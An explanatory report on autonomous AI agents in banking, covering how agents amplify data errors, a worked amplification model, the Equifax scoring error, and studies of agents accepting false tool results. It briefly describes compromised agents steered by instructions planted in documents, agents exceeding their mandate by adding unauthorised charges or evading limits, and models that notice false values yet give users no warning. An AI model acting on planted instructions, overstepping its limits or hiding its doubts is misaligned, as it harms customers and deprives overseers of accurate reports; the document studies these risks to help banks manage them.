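# Autonomous AI agents in banks: how they amplify data errors and how a compromised agent is contained

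## What is an autonomous financial agent, and what can it do inside a bank?

An autonomous financial agent is an AI system that pursues a goal a bank has set for it, such as collecting late loan repayments, vetting a new client or matching two sets of transaction records. It plans the steps and carries them out through other software, with little or no human approval of each step. Most such agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software turns the model's output into actions, such as looking up an account or sending a letter.

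FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, described agents in a December 2025 report as systems "capable of autonomously performing and completing tasks" on someone's behalf, as quoted in Diagrid's *The 2026 Compliance Checklist for AI Agents in Banking*. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, writing for the consultancy Deloitte, list three attributes: an agent works out its own approach to a goal, connects to tools, data and other agents, and runs with minimal supervision. These attributes distinguish agents from scripts, which cannot choose their approach, from chatbots, which have no tools, and from assistants, which need a clerk to approve every step.

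### The agent's cycle

Suppose a bank uses an agent to chase late repayments. A borrower's £240 instalment is due on 1 March, and the agent reaches the account on 8 March.

1. The agent's software queries a loan database and gets back a record: £240 due on 1 March, last payment received on 1 February.
2. It passes the record to the language model, along with the goal, the bank's collections policy and a list of the tools the agent may use. The model's output is a plan: the account is seven days overdue, the policy calls for a written demand after five days, and a demand needs an address.
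3. The model produces a short structured request for the customer's address. It has no direct grip on the bank's systems; the surrounding software reads the request and runs it.
4. The address comes back and joins the text that the model works from.
5. The model requests the demand letter, receives a confirmation that the letter has gone, and adds a note to check the account again in two weeks. The agent moves to the next account.

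Nobody at the bank wrote this sequence down beforehand. If the address had been missing, the agent might have searched old correspondence for one. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) describes this as a move from automating single predictions to automating whole workflows, and divides a financial agent into four layers: data perception, reasoning, strategy generation, and execution with control. The paper is about markets, but the layers fit the collections case reasonably well. Running the query is perception, finding that the account is overdue is reasoning, choosing a letter over a phone call is strategy, and sending the letter is execution.

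The agent infers "overdue" from a due date and the absence of a payment, because the word itself is not in the record. Every later step depends on that inference.

### How an agent differs from a credit-scoring model

A credit-scoring model takes in facts about an applicant, such as income and past repayments, and estimates the chance of default, say 4%. The bank then decides what to do, either by having a loan officer weigh the estimate or by applying a fixed rule such as "decline above 6%".

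US supervisors' 2026 guidance on model risk is aimed at tools of this kind. It defines a model as a method that processes input data "into quantitative estimates", and RiskTemplate's *Regulatory Compliance* (2026) lists credit scoring among the uses still in scope. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a commentary on the guidance, points out that agents produce actions instead, and that a test of accuracy does not carry over to an action. A bank needs to know whether it authorised the action, whether it can reverse it and how far the effects can reach.

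Agents are not sharply distinct from older bank software, which can also act without a person. Where a fixed rule applies a model's score, the decision is automatic, and banks were sending automatic payment reminders long before language models existed. The difference is that an agent chooses its own steps. In a rule-based system, a programmer has decided which field to read and which letter to send, and the bank can test each branch before launch. An agent can combine its tools in any order that the surrounding software permits, so the bank cannot list every path in advance.

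### What the agent reads and what it can change

For each kind of fact, a bank usually treats one database as authoritative, called the *system of record*. This is the core ledger for balances and perhaps a separate customer file for addresses. Other departments work from copies, which the bank may refresh every few seconds or only overnight. An agent often reads a copy because heavy querying can slow the ledger down. A repayment recorded in the ledger this morning may therefore be missing from the copy the collections agent reads this afternoon.

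Agents also search document stores that hold contracts, policies, letters and emails. The volumes can be large. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) reports that Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Claude, Anthropic's language model. Many agents also have a memory, which consists of notes from earlier runs that the software feeds back to the model. Goss and colleagues warn that defects in this memory can distort how an agent interprets customer profiles or transaction flows. In the collections case, a wrong note ("customer ignores letters") could affect how an account is handled for months after the original error.

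An agent's *upstream data* is all the records, feeds and documents that other systems or people produce and the agent reads before it acts. An agent can also change other systems. The collections agent can send letters and update the customer's file, and a different agent might post entries to a ledger or instruct a payment.

An outside supplier usually owns part of a bank's agent system. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found that 63% of the financial firms it surveyed run internal workflows on language models or similar systems from outside suppliers. According to Goss and colleagues, banks that adopt a vendor's agent often cannot see when the vendor updates the model, how the memory works or how the agent selects its tools. According to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, only 24% of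 the British firms in an October 2026 survey by regulators claimed a deep understanding of their third-party AI systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

### Credentials and payments that nobody can recall

An agent gets into any of these systems by presenting a *credential*, which is a password, cryptographic key or temporary token that proves which user or program is making the request. The receiving system looks up what that identity is allowed to do, then carries out or refuses the request. It usually has no way to assess the reason for a request, so an agent allowed to send payment demands can send one to a customer who has already paid. A thief who has copied the agent's key can make the same requests as the agent.

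The arrangement matters most for payments, because some of them cannot be undone. *Finality* is the point after which the sender can no longer withdraw a payment and can get the money back only if the recipient returns it or a court orders it. In the United States, transfers over Fedwire and FedNow, two Federal Reserve services, become final when the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank. On FedNow that takes seconds. The slower ACH network, which carries most payroll and many household bills, lets a sender reverse an entry within five banking days, but only for certain errors, such as a duplicate or a wrong amount. The recipient may have emptied the account by then. Between the instruction and finality, a payment is an *in-flight action*, which the agent has sent but the bank may still be able to stop.

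Actions that move no money also differ in how fully a bank can undo them. A bank can refund a late fee with one ledger entry. It can also correct a false report to a credit bureau, but by then another lender may have refused the customer a loan because of the report.

### The bank's own agents and the customers' agents

The collections agent belongs to the bank, which sets its goal, issues its credentials and can switch it off. Customers have also begun to use their own agents, such as software that pays bills or moves savings on their instructions. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* names "agentic payments" as an emerging use that could change how people start and manage transactions.

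A bank has much less control over a customer's agent than over its own. It did not choose the model and cannot inspect the instructions. It sees only a series of requests, which may arrive under the customer's own login. Two industry leaders said at a banking conference in June 2026 that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). Such controls commonly compare a session with the customer's usual device and habits, so an honest agent can look as unusual as a thief. Some banks block outside agents. Goss and colleagues expect banks' agents to deal directly with customers' agents in time, which would make the customer's agent a kind of counterparty.

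### How far banks have deployed agents

Most large financial firms now report using agents, but very few let one act freely. The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 105 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies completed the part on agents. Of these, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The regulators also asked how much autonomy firms give their agents. A firm could report more than one level, and the last column of the table applies each level to the collections example.

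| Level of autonomy | Share of firms | What a collections agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 80% | Flag the account as overdue; a clerk decides and sends the demand |
| Action within predefined rules | 46% | Send the demand itself when the account meets set conditions |
| Conditional autonomy | 22% | Send reminders itself, but wait for approval before, say, adding a fee |
| Broad autonomy | 2% | Choose whom to pursue and how, with limited human involvement at the time |

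Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms. Productivity and coding agents were the most common types, while 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications. No more than 9% expected to use them within the year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

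Other surveys give lower totals, partly because they count different things. The consultancy KPMG found in June 2026 that 51% of banks were piloting agents, according to PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026). In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's global survey, 52% of financial firms were adopting agents, but 29% were still at the pilot stage. The sample included 203 young technology firms and 149 traditional institutions. Among the traditional institutions, 45% were adopting agents.

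It is unclear how many of these systems are agents. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises taking claims of adoption "with a pinch of salt" because the industry has no clear definition. *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI* (Kell, 2026) calls Bank of America's EricaAssist an AI agent. It gives guidance to more than 18,000 customer service staff and shortens calls by nearly a minute, but a person still does whatever the customer asked for. The British headline figure has the same weakness, because 80% is both the share of firms with agents and the share that uses them for decision support. If an agent must be able to act, the 46% is probably the better estimate, though even that may include older rule-based automation relabelled as agents.

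The trend towards more autonomous agents in banks is clearer than how much autonomy those agents have now. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) describes large US banks giving agents jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management. PYMNTS reports that Goldman Sachs is developing agents with Anthropic for transaction accounting and client vetting. Bank of America's technology chief, Hari Gopalkrishnan, also wants systems that act on their own but has moved more slowly towards them. He told Kell that recent incidents of agents "going rogue" had vindicated the caution. Gong expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working as supervised assistants or within tight limits.

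A person can supervise an agent by approving each action (*human in the loop*) or by watching it, with the ability to intervene (*human on the loop*). Goss and colleagues argue that approving every action could cancel the efficiency that banks buy agents for, which pushes banks towards human-on-the-loop supervision.

### Two ways to go wrong

Firms outside the 2% also have reason to worry, because an agent in the 46% group can follow the bank's rules exactly and still do harm if the information it reads is false.

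Suppose the borrower did pay the £240, on 27 February, but mistyped the loan number. The money went into a holding account for unmatched payments, and the loan record still shows nothing received. The agent reads the record and applies the policy correctly, and sends a demand to someone who owes nothing. No attacker is involved and the model has no defect, since a perfect model would have sent the same letter given the same record. Tests before launch would not have caught the problem either, because they check whether the agent draws the right conclusion from a record, and here the record itself is wrong. A clerk with the same screen could make the same mistake, but the agent will repeat it for every account with the same fault, as fast as its software runs.

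Faulty records are not rare in banks. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 49% of traditional institutions named the availability and quality of data as an obstacle to adopting AI, and 72% of the vendors who work with such institutions cited data quality and completeness. The survey collected opinions and did not measure error rates, but its respondents are the people who would have to connect an agent to the data.

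The other failure is a *compromised agent*, one whose actions no longer follow the purpose the bank authorised. An attacker may be steering it, for instance through instructions planted in a letter it reads, or someone may have stolen its credentials. The agent may also exceed its mandate with no outsider involved, as when a collections agent with the goal of recovering more money adds charges that the policy does not allow. Goss and colleagues describe a hypothetical payment-routing agent that gets around its limits and misallocates funds. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an unexpected step towards an assigned goal can be hard to spot at the time, and that the problems can compound while the agent keeps working inside the bank's systems.

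The two failures can look alike as they happen, since both can involve valid credentials, well-formed requests and angry customers, but they need different remedies. Cutting off a compromised agent removes the source of the wrong actions. If the bank cuts off the collections agent, the letters stop, but the loan record still shows the £240 as unpaid, and the clerk who takes over the account will read the same record.

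## How does a small data error become a large loss?

One wrong record costs a bank little. A borrower whose £240 repayment sat in a holding account gets a demand for payment, complains and receives an apology. The loss becomes serious when many records are faulty and the bank acts on them before anyone notices. The size of the loss therefore depends on how much bad data the bank holds and how fast an agent works through it.

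### The state of bank data

Banks rarely publish error rates for their records. The closest public evidence comes from BCBS 239, a set of principles from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body that sets standards for bank regulation. The committee wrote them because many banks could not add up their risks quickly or accurately during the financial crisis that began in 2007. The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013) include several demands that bear on what an agent reads:

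- A bank should check its risk data against the original sources and work towards a single authoritative source for each type of risk.
- It should keep a "dictionary" of terms, so that a word means the same thing in every department, and use single identifiers for customers and accounts.
- The data should be complete and up to date, and the bank should be able to answer new questions from it at short notice.
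- Reports should pass reasonableness checks, which test whether figures are plausible, and the bank should list and explain the exceptions.

The largest banks had until January 2016 to comply with the Basel Committee's principles for aggregating risk data. The Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) gives supervisors' ratings of 31 global banks, based on data from June 2022. Only two banks fully complied with every principle, and there was no principle that all 31 fully complied with.

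Most banks scored 3 or 4 on a four-point scale, and a 3 calls for only minor work, so "two of 31" makes the position sound worse than it was. The lack of progress is harder to excuse. Average ratings for timeliness and for the accuracy of risk reports fell between 2019 and 2022, although the committee notes that tougher inspections may explain some of the changes. *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (Kutler, 2026) cites a PwC analysis in which the overall average rose by just 0.03 points over those three years. Some banks rated themselves fully compliant while running multi-year programmes to repair their data.

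The Basel Committee's January 2026 newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, describes much the same difficulties, though it gives no new ratings. Banks still struggle with *data lineage*, the documented path of a piece of data from its origin to its use. Old systems and scattered data stores make the path hard to trace, and it keeps changing as banks alter their systems. A bank without good lineage may find a wrong balance but not know which other systems or agents have already used it.

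This evidence is indirect. BCBS 239 applies to the data a bank uses to manage its risks, such as its total exposure to one company, and only suggests that banks might extend the principles to everyday operations. The loan record that a collections agent reads may well fall outside its scope. The ratings show that large banks struggle to make their systems agree, but they do not measure what share of customer records is wrong.

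### Kinds of fault

The table applies five common faults to the collections agent.

| Fault | What is wrong | What the collections agent meets |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | The record used to be right | Last night's copy of the loan record, without this morning's repayment |
| Contradictory | Two systems disagree | The ledger shows the instalment as paid, the collections file shows it as overdue |
| Missing | A fact is absent | No repayment on the loan record, because the money is in a holding account |
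| Duplicated | One fact appears twice | Two entries for the same £240 debt, so the agent demands £480 |
| Different meaning | Two systems use one label for different things | "Days overdue" counted from the due date, when the policy counts from the end of a ten-day grace period |

In the last row, every system is correct by its own definition. The agent reads "8 days overdue", applies the rule that a demand goes out after five days, and sends the letter a week early. A checker can see that an address field is blank, but here no single record contains an error to find.

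Supervisors have found several of these faults in practice. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, reviewed small-business lending and found banks relying on outdated data in their assessments, according to its *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025). Its inspectors examining how banks calculate their capital requirements also found loans and other exposures in the wrong categories.

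Equifax, a large US credit bureau, has produced both contradictory and duplicate information. Lenders buy its consumer files to decide whom to lend to. The CFPB (2025), the US consumer finance regulator, found that some Equifax letters told a consumer both that the company had verified a disputed item as accurate and that it had deleted the item. A coding error in March 2022 also duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 consumer files. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the cleanup, it found 10,000 more, some dating back to January 2020 or earlier.

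### How an agent enlarges a fault

Banks had all these faults before they had agents, and people made wrong decisions because of them. An agent acting on the same faults makes more wrong decisions and makes them sooner.

The most obvious reason is speed. Clerks take weeks to work through a large loan book, so a customer can complain about one of the first letters while most accounts are still untouched. An agent may finish the whole book before any customer has read a letter. Older automation carried the same risk. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour.

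An agent can also take several actions based on one wrong inference. If it wrongly concludes that an account is overdue, it might send a demand, add a late fee, report the missed payment to a credit bureau and lower the customer's credit limit, all in a single run. In a manual process, different departments might take those steps days apart, and each would have a chance to question the balance.

The agent may also replace the clerk who would have noticed the error. A clerk might remember that the customer phoned yesterday to confirm the payment, or find it odd that forty borrowers from the same employer all missed the same instalment. Clerks make errors too, so the Basel Committee wanted banks to combine risk data largely automatically and use people where professional judgement is needed. An agent that takes over the whole task removes the clerk's typing mistakes, but also the chance that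 the clerk will notice something suspicious. Experiments with deliberately corrupted data test whether agents can notice such problems themselves.

#### When the agent's output becomes its data

A fault can also grow through the agent's own notes. Suppose the collections agent writes "missed March instalment" in the customer's file. When it reads the note a month later, the note looks like a second piece of evidence, although both pieces come from the same missing repayment.

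In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that answered questions from a store of records, wrote its answers back into the store and later drew on them again. Nothing was ever deleted. In 220 runs that began with 90% of the records false, the store tended to end up either mostly clean or mostly false. Only 3.6% of runs ended in a band between these two outcomes, compared with 20.6% if the results had been evenly spread. Few runs ended in that band when 10%, 30% or 50% of the records were false at the start, either.

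Whether a store ends up mostly true or mostly false depends on how readily the model copies a falsehood as more of the records it retrieves contain one. When all the retrieved records were false, models copied them 71% of the time for the real-world facts they had learned least well in training, and 41% for those they had learned best. A customer's March balance isn't in any model's training data, so bank records probably belong at the higher end of that range. Using a more capable model did not solve the problem. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the store ended up mostly false in all 20 runs.

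The simulation differs considerably from a bank. Even in its cleanest store, 10% of the records were false at the start, probably a much higher share than in most loan books, and the agent drew records at random. When Chen and colleagues instead ranked records by similarity to the question, as many real systems do, the share of runs that ended with mostly false records changed by 50 percentage points. They make no claim about how often the loop occurs in deployed agents, but the experiment does show that a store can get worse without new errors from outside.

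#### When many agents read one source

A large bank might have separate agents for collections, credit limits and customer service, all reading the same loan record. If the record shows a debt that the customer doesn't owe, the collections agent demands payment, the credit agent cuts the customer's limit and the service agent tells the customer that the debt is real. A manager who sees that all three agree may conclude that the record is correct.

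In a related argument about whole markets, Gong says that firms become more likely to act alike when their agents share data sources and technical infrastructure, and that the effects arrive faster when decisions connect directly to execution. The argument is a conceptual model, and the paper's small empirical exercise does not test it.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank has 200,000 loan accounts and 0.5% of them, or 1,000, show a wrong balance that makes the customer look overdue. Someone notices the fault after three days. Staff who handle 2,000 accounts a day will have checked 6,000 by then and sent 30 wrong payment demands. An agent that handles every account on the first day will have sent all 1,000 before anyone notices.

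The *amplification factor* is the number of wrong actions an agent takes before the error is detected, divided by the number staff would have taken on the same data under the earlier process. Here it is 1,000 ÷ 30, or about 33.

The general formula is:

```
wrong actions = the smaller of (N × e) and (r × e × T)
loss          = wrong actions × c × u
```

*N* is the number of accounts, *e* is the share of accounts with the fault, *r* is the number of accounts handled per day, and *T* is the number of days until someone notices. *c* is the number of consequences per wrong action, and *u* is the average unrecovered loss to the bank or its customers per consequence. The first line takes the smaller figure because a book with 1,000 wrong balances can produce at most 1,000 wrong demands, however fast the accounts are handled.

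If each wrong demand has three consequences, with an average unrecovered loss of £15 per consequence, the staff's mistakes cost £1,350 and the agent's cost £45,000. Both sums are small for a large bank. But the result depends heavily on *u*. If the same 1,000 faults led an agent to pay out £2,000 per account, and the bank failed to recover a fifth of the money, the loss would be £400,000.

The error rate *e* drops out of the amplification factor, because it multiplies both sides of the division. Cleaner data means fewer wrong actions in total, but the agent still takes 33 times as many as the staff would have. Detection time has a less obvious effect:

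| Fault noticed after | Wrong demands by staff | Wrong demands by the agent | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (of an 8-hour day) | about 1 | 125 | 100 |
| 1 day | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3 days | 30 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 10 days | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 days | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

If nobody notices the error for 100 days, the staff work through the whole book and make every mistake the agent made. The bank loses the chance to stop partway when it uses an agent. Detecting the error in one day instead of three spares 20 customers under the manual process and none under the agent. The agent sends all its letters on the first day, so the bank has to detect the error within hours to make any difference.

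The example assumes that the faulty accounts are spread evenly across the book, that each produces one wrong demand and that clerks never spot a bad balance. If the clerks caught half the bad balances, they would send 15 wrong demands and the factor would rise to about 67. A thousand angry customers would probably alert the bank to the agent's errors sooner than ten a day would, but the letters would already have been sent.

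### Independent mistakes and shared faults

Small errors can also add up in another, better-known way. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of getting 20 steps in a row right is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one mistake. For a chance *p* of a mistake per step, the chance of at least one mistake in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

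The calculation holds only if no later step corrects an earlier mistake and the steps are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at another more likely. Independence may be a fair approximation for random slips, such as misreading a date.

The independence assumption fails when steps share faulty data. Suppose all 20 steps rely on one loan record, and 1% of loan records are wrong. Only 1% of runs are then affected, compared with 18% when errors are independent, but all 20 steps in an affected run rely on the false balance. The average number of affected steps per run is 0.2 in both cases.

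The pattern of errors matters more across accounts than within a single run. If an agent handles 200,000 accounts a day and makes independent mistakes on 1% of them, it gets about 2,000 wrong each day, rarely more than 100 above or below that, and the bank can budget for the complaints. If the agent instead makes no mistakes of its own but reads a data feed with a 1% chance each day of being wrong for every account, the long-run average is the same. But the agent may go months without an error and then get all 200,000 accounts wrong in one day. A bank that tests it during an error-free month will not detect this risk.

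Double-checking has the same problem. If two agents each miss 1% of wrong balances, independently of each other, together they miss only one in 10,000. But if the second agent checks the balance against the record that misled the first, it adds almost no protection.

### Equifax's wrong credit scores

Equifax made another error in March 2022, and this one reached many lenders through a single source. On 17 March it changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. Some scoring models use facts that depend on dates, such as whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. According to the CFPB, the new code calculated these from a fixed date instead of the current one, which is the fault called staleness above. The CFPB attributes the error to Equifax introducing "test code" into a live system.

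The error lasted until 8 April. Equifax calculated that more than 600,000 consumers received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax also sold some of the underlying data to other companies, whose scores may have been wrong as a result. The CFPB concluded that thousands of people may have received worse credit terms.

A lender would have had little reason to suspect an error, since a score that is 25 points too low looks like any other score. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Henry Obtains $485,000 from Equifax* (2024) reports that Equifax estimated the error affected about 51,000 Pennsylvanians who had applied for a loan or insurance, and that lenders and insurers set some prices higher than they would have with accurate reports. New York settled separately for $725,000. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles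 complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that Equifax put the number of New Yorkers with lowered scores at about 76,000, while the state's attorney general counted more than 77,000.

Undoing the harm took much longer than correcting the code. Equifax discovered the error in March 2022 but did not notify the affected lenders and insurers until that summer. It offered to reimburse them if they repaid their customers, and dozens did. In March 2024, the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General was still urging lenders to review the loans they had made in those weeks. A borrower whose lender never reviewed the loan may still be paying the higher rate.

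The figures come from settlements, not from a trial. The law firm Orrick (2025) notes that Equifax consented to the federal order without admitting wrongdoing. The order's $15 million penalty does not measure the cost of the scoring error, because according to the CFPB it also covers years of failures in handling consumers' disputes.

The case also does not provide an amplification factor, because no official figure compares the lenders' decisions with those a slower, manual process would have produced. It is good evidence, however, that one fault at a shared source can mislead many firms whose own systems are working properly, and that the harm can continue long after the source is corrected.

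### Could agents repair the data instead?

An agent's speed could also help a bank find errors. Staff who check 2,000 accounts a day need 100 days to compare the whole loan book with a second source, while an agent could do it in one day. If the bank ran that comparison before the collections agent started work, it might catch the 1,000 wrong balances before any letters about them went out.

Data executives at banks and asset managers told Mintori and Malakian (2026), in *AI for data quality control catches on at institutions*, that they have projects under way that use AI to improve data quality. The Basel Committee's 2023 review describes a bank that used machine learning to identify and monitor faults, alongside ordinary checks at the source. But the review found that AI had not yet materially changed how banks handle risk data, and in January 2026 the Committee still described adoption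 as being in its "early stages". Neither document measures how many faults such tools find or how often they raise false alarms.

When most records are right, a repair agent can create more errors than it fixes, even if it rarely changes a correct record. Suppose an agent fixes 95% of the wrong balances in the example but also wrongly changes 1% of the correct ones. It fixes 950 accounts and damages 1,990, so the number of wrong balances rises from 1,000 to 2,040. To reduce the number of wrong balances, the agent would have to damage fewer than about one in 210 of the correct ones.

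The case for agents that find bad data is considerably stronger than the case for agents that change it unsupervised. If the agent only flags suspect accounts, staff receive a list of 2,940, which they can check in a day and a half instead of the 100 days they would need for every account. They then correct 950 faults, and the false alarms only take up their time.

Even a good detector needs something trustworthy to compare against. If three systems copy their balance from one faulty feed, a detector that looks for the odd one out will flag the correct ledger. Chen and colleagues saw this problem in a simulation when they added a check that admitted a new record only if it was consistent with those already in the store. In stores that were mostly false, the check protected the false majority. Labelling records by origin helped only when the label reliably indicated accuracy. Adding verified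 records did help, and their timing mattered more than their number, because whether a store became more or less accurate was largely determined within the first few steps. For a bank, this favours checking an agent's notes from its first days in use over a large clean-up later.

A repair also has to last. The CFPB found that Equifax let some data suppliers send bulk files that could overwrite earlier corrections. Debts deleted after a dispute could also return when the lender sold them to a new collector, because Equifax's matching rules recognized only near-exact copies of the old entry. Similarly, if an agent corrects the collections department's copy of a balance but the overnight refresh still uses the faulty feed, the wrong figure will return the next morning.

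## Do AI agents notice when their data is wrong?

The worked example above assumed that the agent never spots a wrong balance. Researchers test this assumption by changing what an agent's tool returns and checking whether the false value ends up in the agent's answer. In these tests, agents often accept plausible false values, and some do so even after writing that the value looks wrong. Nearly all the evidence comes from general-knowledge questions, arithmetic and simulated office tasks, so a bank has to apply it with care.

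### How often agents accept a false result

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, which ran 14 language models with three tools. In each case, the researchers took a genuine result and changed only the part that mattered for the answer.

- With web search, the agents answered 418 factual questions. The researchers rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer, for example by naming the former chancellor Olaf Scholz as Germany's current one.
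- A sub-agent is a second language model that does part of the work. Here it summarised papers and novels, and the researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one.
- A code executor runs programs that the agent writes. The agents used it for 300 calculations, and the researchers changed the size of every number in the output by a factor of up to two. In half of the problems they also reversed the sign.

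The *adoption rate* is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer uses the false value, counting only runs in which the agent received it. A high rate isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent searches the web when the model may not know the answer. The *override rate* is the same share for only those questions that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts, so it measures how often the agent gives up a right answer for a wrong one.

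| Tool | Mean adoption rate | Mean override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Individual results differ widely from the averages. Muse-Glimmer-30B, a fairly small model, adopted only 4.9% of the false calculations but 67.7% of the false search results. The GPT models in the test solved between 85% and 94% of the calculations unaided, but they gave up about half or more of those correct answers when the code executor returned a wrong one.

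The agents were much more likely to accept errors that looked normal, as most wrong balances do. They adopted a false calculation 56.3% of the time when it had the right sign, compared with 14.7% when the sign was reversed. They adopted search results that answered an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, 12.6% of the time.

Models adopted wrong data less often when they were familiar with the subject. The adoption rate was 59.7% for facts that never change and 76.6% for facts that change quickly. For summaries of scientific papers, it was 24.0% when the paper appeared before the models' training ended and 55.4% when it appeared afterwards. Bank records are probably among the harder cases here too.

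Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four larger commercial models. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false answer about half the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 59% of the time. Their override rates were between 33% and 40%. With so few questions, each figure could easily be off by ten percentage points, but larger models clearly have the problem too.

#### Longer tasks

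Bank work usually involves several steps, and two of the extended tests resemble it more closely. In one, six models had to look up a literary fact, find the matching value in a table and calculate with it, much as a bank agent might look up a customer's loan type, find the interest rate for that type and work out a charge. The agents solved more than 98% of the 54 problems when the results they received were correct. When both the fact and the calculation were false, accuracy fell to 26.2% if the fact came from a sub-agent and to 19.8% if it came from a search.

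In the other test, seven models answered questions about long documents using only a sub-agent's report. When the researchers changed one decisive sentence in each report, the models adopted the false answer 94.7% of the time, and the override rate was 91.9%. An agent that relies solely on another agent's summary of a customer's file would be in a similar position.

How information reaches a model can also matter. Six models adopted 40.2% of false calculations when they came from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the same numbers were in the user's message. The two conditions also differed in other ways, such as whether the model had a tool to call. For search results, the gap was small. Still, a bank that tests a model by pasting figures into a chat window may get a misleadingly good result.

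### Doubts that do not reach the user

An agent that accepts a doubtful value could still limit the harm by warning someone. Yang and colleagues found a warning in only 4.2% of the final answers that used a false search result or calculation. One model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, gave a warning in about half of its answers that used a false search result. Excluding that model, the overall rate was 1.5%.

The models sometimes noticed an error without warning the user. Nearly every model made more tool calls when the code executor returned false numbers. The clearest evidence is in the *reasoning traces*, the text that some models write before their final answer. Two Qwen models, whose full traces were available, questioned the result in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they went on to adopt a false calculation. In 73% and 64% of these runs, the trace contained the correct number. The final answer included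 a warning in only 12 of 528 cases.

These figures need some caution because the count of traces that questioned a result included remarks about rounding or formatting, and because the researchers had only summaries of the GPT and Gemini models' reasoning. The two GPT models' summaries mentioned a conflict in fewer than 15% of cases, but it is hard to tell whether those models noticed fewer conflicts or the summaries left them out.

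False results could also be detected in the models' internal activity. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity of three models just after a code result arrived. It separated true results from false ones almost perfectly, even though the models had accepted both. But these results were calculations, which a model can estimate for itself. There is no reason to expect the same detection to work for an account balance that the model has no way to estimate.

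Chen and colleagues found a comparable gap in their simulation of an agent that reads its own earlier notes. When the notes were contaminated, sampling eight answers instead of one raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer by 38 percentage points. More attempts will always raise that chance somewhat, but the size of the increase suggests that the false records made correct answers rarer without removing the information needed to produce them.

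### Faults without an error message

A tool can work correctly and still return data about the wrong customer. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested this with simulated calendars, weather services, patient records and shops. Just before an agent's first tool call ran, the test software replaced one *argument*, a value that specifies the request, with another valid one. For example, the altered call might request the weather in Manchester instead of London, or look up a different patient. The tool answered the altered request correctly, so the agent could notice the change only if it saw that the reply was about the wrong city or person.

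Seven models did the same tasks with and without the change. Of the 516 tasks they got right without it, they failed 286 (55.4%) with it. The failure rate was 67.1% when the altered call ran without a technical error. In 157 of the 286 failures, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. Another 39 were refusals, which counted as failures, although a bank would much prefer a refusal to a payment from the wrong account.

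The exact rates are a poor guide to current agents. The models date from 2025 or earlier, they failed 52.4% of the tasks even without interference, and their instructions didn't list the arguments each tool needed. There was also some random variation, since 47 tasks went from wrong to right after the change.

Gurram checked each run against the correct tool result and found that the change raised the error rate by 22 percentage points. When a panel of three language models scored the runs with only a description of the task, the measured increase was 2.5 points. A bank that uses one model to grade another without giving it the true record could therefore miss most of the added errors.

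*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) compared faults that produce an error message with faults that don't. The study ran five agents through 120 scenarios, ten for each type of fault. Four of the types were attacks, which the table leaves out. An agent passed if it handled the fault properly, for instance by reporting a failed connection or warning that a figure might be out of date. The study also tested several repairs on the weakest agent, which used a Llama model.

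| Fault | Mean passes out of 10, five agents | Weakest agent, no repair | Weakest agent, best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 8.6 | 3 | 10 |
| Server error | 9.4 | 5 | 10 |
| Permission denied | 8.8 | 3 | 10 |
| Renamed field | 10.0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stale data | 5.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Contradictory data | 5.2 | 6 | 7 |
| Answer to a different question | 4.6 | 3 | 4 |
| Empty result, no error | 4.2 | 1 | 7 |

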